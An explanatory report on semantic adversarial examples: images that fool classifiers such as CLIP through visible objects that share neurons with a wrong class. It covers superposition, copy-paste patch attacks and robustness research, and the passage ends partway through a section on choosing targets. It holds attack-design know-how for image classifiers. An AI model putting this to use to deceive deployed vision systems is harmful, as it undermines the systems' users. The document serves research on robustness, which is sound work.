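# Semantic adversarial examples built from concepts that share a neuron

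## What is a semantic adversarial example?

A semantic adversarial example is an image whose recognisable content causes a classifier to give it the wrong label. Most research on fooling image classifiers concerns changes to pixels that are too small for a person to notice. In a semantic adversarial example, a person can name every object in the picture and easily choose the right label. An attacker can design such pictures because a single unit inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so showing the network one of them can raise its score for another.

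In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automatically produced pictures of this kind to target CLIP, OpenAI's widely used image model. They illustrate the idea with a cat, a dog and an elephant. Suppose that one neuron in CLIP pushes the model's output towards both "elephant" and "dog". If we add an elephant to a picture of a cat and have CLIP choose between "cat" and "dog", the elephant activates the neuron, which raises the score of "dog". CLIP may then choose "dog" although the picture contains no dog. The elephant is a spurious cue, meaning something in the image that raises the score of a class it does not belong to.

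### Classifiers, neurons and directions

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose layers each turn one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and outputs the result, a single number called its activation. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

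The version of CLIP that Gandelsman and colleagues study cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, or list of numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, from which it computes its final output. The model then alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one vector to another, and layers of neurons, which process each vector separately. A neuron therefore has one activation for every patch and one for the class token. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, and the layer multiplies this by the activation and adds the result to the vector it is processing. Researchers say that the neuron "writes" in the direction of its fixed vector, by an amount set by the activation.

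"Direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning here, but in a space with many more than three dimensions. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a layer's representation as the vector space formed by the activations of all its neurons. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is one of the axes. They also propose, explicitly as speculation, that the concepts a network has learned correspond to directions. CLIP is convenient for studying this because words also have directions in its output space.

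### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors in one shared space. In each training step CLIP received a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training moved the vector of each image closer to the vector of its own text and away from those of all the other texts in the batch. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Let $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ stand for the two encoders. If an image $I$ has the vector $p=M_{\text{image}}(I)$ and a text $t$ has the vector $q=M_{\text{text}}(t)$, their cosine similarity is

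$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\langle p,q\rangle}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}.$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the value. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

A trained CLIP can classify images without further training or labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template to produce texts such as "A photo of a cat", then encodes them with CLIP. CLIP assigns the image to the class whose encoded text has the highest cosine similarity with the encoded image. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28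 million labelled images.

An example with invented numbers shows how one neuron can change the answer. The shared space has two dimensions. The text for "cat" is at (1, 0) and the text for "dog" is at (0.6, 0.8), so both vectors have length 1. The text for "elephant" is at (−0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a cat is at (4, 1). One neuron writes in the direction (0, 1), which is halfway between "dog" and "elephant", with a cosine of 0.8 to each, and at a right angle to "cat". Adding an elephant to the picture gives the neuron an activation of 2, which moves the image from (4, 1) to (4, 3).

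| Image | Position | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat alone | (4, 1) | 0.97 | 0.78 | cat |
| Cat with elephant | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.96 | dog |

Any activation above 1 would have been enough to change the label. In the real model, an elephant would also affect many other neurons, many of which would push towards "elephant". The answer would still be wrong, because "elephant" is not on the list and CLIP has to choose one of the two names that are.

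The margins can also be much thinner than in the table. CLIP turns similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a factor learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and then applying the softmax function. With two classes and a factor of 100, a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity gives the leading class a probability of 88%. A spurious cue that shifts the similarities by a few hundredths can therefore make CLIP switch from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one.

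### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier older than CLIP. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that neuron 4e:55 detects some visual property shared by cats and cars. Their evidence comes from feature visualisation, a technique that starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to raise one neuron's activation. For 4e:55, the technique produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a version of the same test. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should also activate it, but the site says that researchers who ran such experiments found only cats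 and cars did.

CLIP's neurons are less clear-cut. The four common words that best describe the direction of neuron 2914, in the ninth of the model's twelve layers, are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which the neuron has its largest effects show both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues present it as polysemantic. When they described it with whole phrases, the top four included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsement and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. A sceptic could call it a neuron for luxury, though the neck folds fit that reading badly. Whether two concepts count as "unrelated" is a judgement, but the attack does not depend on it. A neuron that links yachts to cars through wealth is as useful to an attacker as one that links them by accident, provided that a yacht in the picture raises the score of "automobile" when no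 automobile is there.

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Radford and colleagues use the term "polysemy" for a separate problem, ambiguous words. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and CLIP's text encoder can't tell from the word "crane" alone which one the user means. This problem comes from the class names, and a longer prompt can fix it.

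### Norm-bounded attacks

The standard adversarial example starts from an existing image. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a change $d$ such that

$$\|d\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+d)\neq y.$$

The norm $\|d\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed, hence the name norm-bounded attack. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, an $\ell_\infty$ bound permits a tiny change to every pixel value at once, while an $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without both the norm and the limit.

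The limit on the change $d$ stands in for human judgement. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. If $x+d$ looks just like $x$, the label of $x$ must still be right, so nobody has to inspect the altered image to know that the classifier has erred.

A text-to-image model draws each of Gandelsman and colleagues' pictures from a written description, so there is no original $x$ and no distance to measure. A person has to look at each picture to establish its correct label. *VENOM* (2025), a paper on generating adversarial images from text, defines an adversarial example as an image that people perceive as natural and realistic but that the model labels differently from a human. Researchers call these unrestricted adversarial examples, and they include images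 generated without a starting image.

The human label in that definition depends on the question. Someone shown a cat beside an elephant, without a list of options, might well answer "elephant", and the same answer from CLIP would hardly count as an error. The picture is a clear failure only when the list contains "cat" and "dog" and the picture contains a cat and no dog. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore worked with pairs of classes and removed by hand every generated image that lacked the correct object or included the wrong one.

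### Other meanings of the term

The term "semantic adversarial example" was already in use before the CLIP study. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used it for an image that an attacker may alter by any amount, provided a person still recognises the same object. Their method shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount, keeps the brightness unchanged, and tries up to 1,000 random shifts until the classifier makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship, this cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue shift was enough. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

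*TRAIL* (2025), a paper on attacks with image generators, still describes semantic attacks as changes of hue and saturation. Other researchers have altered the texture of objects or the hair colour in portraits, and Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, group all of these under unrestricted attacks. Their formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example has three conditions: people give the altered image the same label as the original, the model gives it a different one, and people do not rate the altered image as noticeably more modified than the original. In their experiments with 346 participants, all six of the colour-based and generator-based attacks tested failed the last condition. The definition needs an original for comparison, so it leaves out images made from scratch, as the paper acknowledges.

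In the colour-shift literature, "semantic" refers to what the attack preserves, since a ship is still a ship after it turns purple. In the CLIP study, it refers to what causes the error, which is a second recognisable thing in the picture. The definition in *VENOM* is wider than either because it doesn't depend on why the model errs, so it could include a generated image that fools a classifier through faint patterns no viewer would notice.

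In this report, a semantic adversarial example is an image that fools a classifier by the recognisable things it shows, whether the attacker pasted one of them into a photograph or had a generator draw the whole scene. The true class is the class the image shows, and the target class is the wrong class the attacker wants the model to choose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label, from untargeted ones, in which any wrong label will do. When there are only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. An arrow points from the true class to the target class, so "ship → truck" means a picture of a ship that the attacker wants CLIP to classify as a truck. The tables of Gandelsman and colleagues use the same order, although one sentence in their text swaps the symbols for the two classes.

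## Why do unrelated concepts share neurons, and does sharing make a network easier to fool?

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that images vary in far more ways than any layer of a network has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network can still store a large number of features, meaning properties of the input such as the presence of a car, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. They called this superposition. It causes interference, because the directions overlap and one stored feature adds a false signal to the reading of another.

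Some familiar networks have more classes than dimensions in which to represent them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, a small image classifier that computes its scores for ImageNet's thousand classes from a vector of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the thousand class directions must overlap.

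Suppose that a layer's vector $h$ is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is the interference. Every other feature that is present adds its own strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the one being read. This contribution is zero only when the two directions are at a right angle.

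### Why overlap usually costs little

Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a case in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present. If the network stores the first feature and ignores the second, the average squared error is $p$. It can instead store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that the sign shows which one is present. This code fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both seem absent. That produces two errors with probability $p^2$, for an average of $2p^2$. If each feature is present in one input out of ten, sharing the dimension cuts the average error from 0.1 to 0.02. Sharing is better whenever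 $p$ is below one half.

Separating the two features in this code requires a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The best linear function recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues let training find the arrangement. Their toy model takes a vector $x$ of artificial features, most of them zero, compresses it into fewer numbers with a matrix $W$, and reconstructs it as

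$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$, a constant for each feature, to make $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. A negative bias removes weak false signals. The trained networks stored some features in dimensions of their own, stored others in shared dimensions and dropped the rest. The sparser the features, the more of them the networks stored per dimension.

This also suggests why concepts that share a neuron can be unrelated. Two features with overlapping directions interfere most when both are present. If the training photographs seldom show a ship and a car together, giving them overlapping directions adds little to the training error. In small networks trained on artificial data, Stevinson and colleagues made classes occur in pairs and found that training placed the directions for the two classes in each pair at right angles. But an attacker can compose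 a picture of things that rarely appeared together in training, and training has not kept the interference between them small.

Rare co-occurrence doesn't fully explain why concepts overlap. In other toy models that Shi and colleagues review, features that often occur together form clusters. In the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, classes that look alike had overlapping directions, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to most other classes. A real network therefore has overlap between similar concepts as well as unrelated ones, and an attacker can use both.

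### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks sometimes fit five features into two dimensions by arranging them in a regular pentagon. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, A's neighbours are B and E. Neighbouring features are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The table gives each feature's reading for two inputs, before any bias or threshold.

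| Features present, at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| B and E | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

When only A is present, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU leaves A at 0.69 and all the others at zero. The reading of A is too low, but the network has identified the right feature.

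When B and E are present and A is not, A's reading is still 2 × cos 72° = 0.62. This is more than three times the reading of either B or E, because their directions are 144° apart and largely cancel. The same bias and ReLU now leave A at 0.31 and everything else at zero, so the only active output is A, the one feature of the three that is absent. No later layer can distinguish this case from A alone at a strength of 0.62, because both produce exactly the same two numbers.

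Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room each feature gets. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between the feature and all features, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. Each feature in the pentagon scores 0.4, so the five together use exactly two dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, without superposition, because its features can still all be at right angles to each other. Shi and colleagues show this by rotating two features that are at right angles. Let A point along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71), where the two entries are the activations of two neurons. The first neuron responds to both features. Adding B to the input raises the first neuron's activation by 0.71 and lowers the second's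 by 0.71. A later layer that reads A adds the two activations and multiplies the total by 0.71, so the two changes cancel and the reading of A stays the same.

An attacker can therefore use a polysemantic neuron only to guess which pictures might fool the classifier. In the example of the cat and the elephant, the elephant changed the label because nothing cancelled the neuron's push towards "dog". In a real network, other neurons may cancel it, so the attacker has to test the picture on the classifier.

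Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks, in which random starting weights tied several features to the same neuron and penalties or noise during training could keep them there. Earlier work had found that dropout, a training method that switches neurons off at random, also makes neurons polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout reduced by up to half the number of features a small network effectively stored. They suggest that the extra copies of each feature take up room that other features would have used.

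It is also easy to find a pattern in what a neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues report a study of BERT, a language model, by Bolukbasi and colleagues. People looked for a common theme among the sentences that most activated a neuron, and found one in 80% of cases. They found one in 82% of cases for random directions, which have no special role in the network, and in 14% for sentences picked at random. Finding a theme is therefore poor evidence that a network has assigned a concept to one particular neuron.

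According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from these other causes.

### Visible objects and small perturbations

A semantic adversarial example relies on a few large terms in the interference sum. The attacker adds one or two objects to the picture at full strength, and these must overlap strongly with the target class. A norm-bounded attack can rely on many small terms instead. If $n$ features each overlap the target by $c$ and the attacker raises each by $\delta$, the target's reading rises by $nc\delta$, while the Euclidean length of the change is only $\delta\sqrt{n}$. With 400 features, an overlap of 0.1 and a rise of 0.05 each, the change has length 1 and the reading rises by 2. If the attacker put the whole change into one of those features, the reading would rise by 0.1.

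The advantage grows as the layer becomes more crowded. Let $W$ have $d$ feature directions of length 1 as its columns, spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, which means that $WW^\top=\frac{d}{m}I$. Changing the features by $\delta$ moves the reading of feature $j$ by $v_j^\top W\delta$. For a change of length $\varepsilon$ this is largest when $\delta$ points along $W^\top v_j$, and it then equals

$$\varepsilon\,\|W^\top v_j\| = \varepsilon\sqrt{v_j^\top WW^\top v_j}=\varepsilon\sqrt{d/m}.$$

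The factor is 1 when there are as many dimensions as features, 1.58 for the pentagon, and 2.24 for five features per dimension. These values leave out biases and thresholds, which remove small false signals but fail once the signals add up to more than the threshold.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses this mechanism to explain why norm-bounded perturbations look like noise. The perturbation affects many features that share only their overlap with the target. The paper adds that an attacker can exploit overlap at every layer, so errors build up through the network.

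Crowding alone gives much less help to someone who wants to use a visible object. A standard lower bound, which Shi and colleagues quote, says that among $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions some pair must have an overlap of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

Fitting ResNet-18's thousand classes into 512 dimensions requires an overlap of 0.03 between directions. An object whose direction overlapped the target class's by that much would add only 3% of its strength to the target's reading. A semantic attack therefore needs concepts whose directions are much closer together than the limited number of dimensions requires. The number of features per dimension doesn't reliably show whether such pairs exist, so the attacker has to find them in the particular model.

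### Tests on artificial networks

The experiments on overlap and vulnerability all make small changes to pixels or to the entries of an artificial input, and none adds a visible object to a picture. They test whether an attacker can exploit overlapping directions at all, so they support the proposed mechanism of semantic adversarial examples only indirectly.

Elhage and colleagues ran the first such test on their toy model. They calculated the most damaging input changes directly from the network's weights and limited each change to a tenth of the average input's length. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

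Gorton and Lewis repeated and extended the experiment with 30 toy models, each of which compressed 100 features into 20 numbers. They increased superposition by reducing the share of features present in an input from 100% to 10% across the models. They then compared each model's vulnerability with that of the model trained with every feature present. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability also rose with features per dimension under a more common kind of attack, which follows the gradient of the network's error, except for one dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

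Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their design has a weakness, because making the features sparser changes the test inputs as well as the network. They argue that this should work against their result, since fewer ReLUs are active on sparse inputs and an attack has fewer routes through the network.

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task with a known rule. Each input contains numbers between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for the various classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and uses them to score each of $k$ classes. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct class after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

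They first derived the best attack. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_j$ and $w_t$ be the directions along which the network reads the true class $j$ and the target class $t$. The change of fixed Euclidean length that most increases the target's score relative to that of the true class satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_j).$$

Each input entry therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and the difference $w_t-w_j$. If all the directions are at right angles, only the evidence for the true class and the target class changes. In the pentagon, however, the best way to turn A into B changes C and E, which belong to neither class, more than it changes A and B. It raises C and lowers E by 1.12 units each for every 0.69 units of change in A and B.

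An ordinary search found attacks that closely matched this formula. Stevinson and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the error while keeping the total change within the limit. The cosine similarity between the attacks it found and the predicted change was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

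When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

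With one class per dimension, accuracy under attack was below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the strict sense, because the measure also counts as errors any inputs the network gets wrong without an attack. With two or more classes per dimension, the wider network did better at the same ratio of classes to dimensions, so robustness depends on width as well as on that ratio.

Attacks also transferred between networks that had arranged their features the same way. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks learned different arrangements, and 5% of the attacks made for one network fooled another. When classes occurred together in a strong and regular pattern, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% of the attacks transferred.

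In these artificial networks, there is strong evidence that overlap causes vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues predicted the form of the attacks in advance, and the attacks failed when the overlap was gone. Shi and colleagues point out a gap in the second result. The experiment removed the overlap by giving the network more room for its classes, so it doesn't show what would happen in a network that had to store more features than dimensions but avoided interference. Such a network is geometrically impossible, although training can change which features overlap and by how much.

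### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10 and three other collections of photographs. They put a narrow layer just before the class scores to control the crowding there. For each successful attack, they measured how far the pixel change moved the score of every class and compared this with the overlaps between class directions in the last layer. They left out the true class and the target class because any successful attack has to move those scores.

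The correlation between the two sets of numbers was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten. In one attack, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can act like a narrow layer by confining a wide network's activity to a few dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

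Overlap in the last layer thus shapes the attacks, but a further test suggests that it is not the main reason they succeed. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary photographs, on photographs with blur, noise or simulated weather, and on photographs with adversarial changes that shift each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the brightness range.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Ordinary photographs | Blur, noise and weather | Adversarial changes |
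|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to reject the rival explanation that a narrow layer makes a network fragile in general, because accuracy under blur and noise follows ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack does not. But the last column also fits their own explanation poorly. In networks of the same design, going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Under attack, the networks with the least overlap still misclassified most of the photographs they had previously classified correctly. The attacks must have exploited something else, perhaps interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or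 a cause unrelated to superposition.

This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. The experiments do not show that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a network with ample capacity, that weakness may not be overlap between concepts.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

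If overlap makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of toy models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same level of sparsity. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Many of the robust models also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

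In real networks the features are unknown, so nobody can count them directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features, each meant to stand for one concept. They applied SAEs to ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different degrees of protection against attacks. At the same number of active SAE features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since crowded features should be harder to separate. They also found that images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351 SAE features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for images altered by a simpler one-step attack.

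This evidence depends on reconstruction error being a good stand-in for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they could think of nothing else that would lower the error, but Shi and colleagues regard the possible confounding factors as untested. There is also no known way to vary superposition directly in a real network, so the ResNet18 results concern the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse.

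Bereska and colleagues measured superposition differently and got a more complicated result. They also train an SAE on a layer's activations, then calculate each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as 2.56, so the measure gives little weight to weak or rare features. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than neurons. In a check on 100 toy models whose features were known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights.

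They then trained networks of several kinds and sizes to resist attacks, using images of handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 objects. This training increased superposition in some networks and reduced it in others. When a network had to distinguish only two classes, the training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the late layers ended up with as many as four times their original number. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it does so by dropping them.

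These results contradict the claim that training against attacks always reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues' abstract presents them as contradicting the broader idea that superposition causes vulnerability. But a network could store more features and still be harder to attack if the overlaps were smaller or fell between features that matter less to the answer. This would fit Gorton and Lewis's conjecture about safer arrangements. The effective number of features does not measure the angles between features, so it cannot detect such a change. The two sets of results may also agree. By Bereska and colleagues' account, a small network with a task as demanding as ImageNet should lose features under this kind of training, as Gorton and Lewis inferred for ResNet18, though Bereska and colleagues did not test ImageNet.

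They also note that the effective number of features depends on the SAE's settings, so it is useful for comparing networks analysed in the same way but is not a literal count. Several of the patterns they found remain unexplained, including cases in which mild training against attacks increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unknown whether, or how often, this overlap makes deep networks in general vulnerable. Finding out would require changing superposition directly. Bereska and colleagues propose building networks with neurons designed to discourage overlap and measuring whether they become harder to fool.

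## How were such images first made by pasting one picture into another?

An attacker can use two overlapping concepts only after finding them in a particular network. From 2019, several research groups looked for such pairs in image classifiers. They tested each pair by pasting a picture of one thing into a photograph of another and seeing whether the label changed. This is called a copy-paste attack when both pictures are natural images. In the earliest work, people chose both the pair of concepts and the picture to paste. Over the next three years, researchers automated most of the search.

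### Patches from an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what InceptionV1 responds to. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded how active a layer's neurons were at one random position in each photograph. They then arranged these lists of activations on a plane so that similar lists lay close together, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. They used feature visualisation to turn each average into a picture. Because the atlas shows combinations of neurons, it can reveal that two concepts share a direction even when no single neuron responds to both.

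To compare two classes, they estimated how much each combination of activations $h$ contributed to the score $s_c$ of class $c$ by computing $h\cdot\nabla_h s_c$, the activations multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with each of them. They then looked for pictures that favoured one class over the other but seemed out of place. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature on the shark side responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

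Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed InceptionV1's top label to "great white shark", while a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Because "baseball" is one of the thousand classes InceptionV1 chooses among, the patch has to be large enough to activate the shared detector but small enough that the baseball's own class does not score highest. An attacker who has CLIP choose between only two names doesn't face this upper limit on size.

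Carter and colleagues called these detectors "multi-use" features and described the concepts involved as very different but visually similar. By contrast, Olah and colleagues found no common visual element in the cats and cars that share a neuron. A third example did not need a shared detector. Noodles pasted beside a frying pan pushed the label towards "wok", probably because the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* also distinguishes a network that relies on a spurious correlation from one that reuses a feature for two classes. The pasted picture looks equally out of place in both cases, so a successful attack does not show which kind of error caused it.

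For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about two photographs out of five. The rate rose to about one in two when the researchers also chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They included patches of random noise as a control, because any patch can change a label by covering part of the original object.

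These rates apply to one network and to patches that people designed after studying the atlas. A person had to choose the classes, notice an odd picture in the atlas, work out what it resembled and find a photograph of that thing, and not every pair of classes led to a patch. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial patches, whose pixels a computer optimises to fool the network, work far more reliably.

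### Describing neurons with logical formulas

Carter and colleagues thought a more systematic search would probably need a different method. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) automated one part of the work, finding out what each neuron responds to. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. A convolutional layer applies each neuron at many positions in the image, so each neuron produces a map of activations.

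They compared these maps with photographs in which people had labelled the individual pixels. The labels covered 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron $n$, they enlarged the map to the size of the photograph and marked the pixels with the highest activations, using a threshold that only 0.5% of all pixels in the collection exceeded. If $M_n$ is the set of marked pixels and $C$ is the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the match between them is their intersection over union:

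$$\text{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{|M_n\cap C|}{|M_n\cup C|}.$$

The IoU is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 200 and they share 50, the union has 250 pixels and the IoU is 0.2.

Bau and colleagues had earlier described each neuron by the single concept with the highest IoU. This works badly for a neuron that responds to several things, so Mu and Andreas allowed formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which starts with single concepts, extends the current formulas by one concept at a time and keeps only the ten with the highest IoU at each step. For neuron 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football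 fields.

The mean IoU across all neurons rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of length 10, with little gain beyond that. Both values are low partly because a neuron marks only 0.5% of all pixels. Its IoU with a concept that covers 5% of them therefore cannot exceed 0.1, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept. Mu and Andreas also suggest that some neurons respond to things the collection has no label for.

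Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. One of these responded to bookcases and fire stations, and another to gyms and windmills. The other 88 neurons each seemed to have a single meaning, but for 28 of them the formula did not make it obvious. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a list of unrelated things, but they decided that the neuron detects vertical rails. Someone who read only the formulas might have counted these 28 as polysemantic too, which would have raised the share to 53%.

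### Using the weights to choose a target

The neurons that Mu and Andreas studied feed directly into the class scores. The network averages each neuron's activation over the whole image to get $\bar a_n$, then calculates the score of class $c$ as

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_n w_{c,n}\,\bar a_n,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $w_{c,n}$ is the weight from neuron $n$ to class $c$. An object that raises the average activation of a neuron by $\Delta$ therefore raises the score of $c$ by $w_{c,n}\Delta$ through that neuron.

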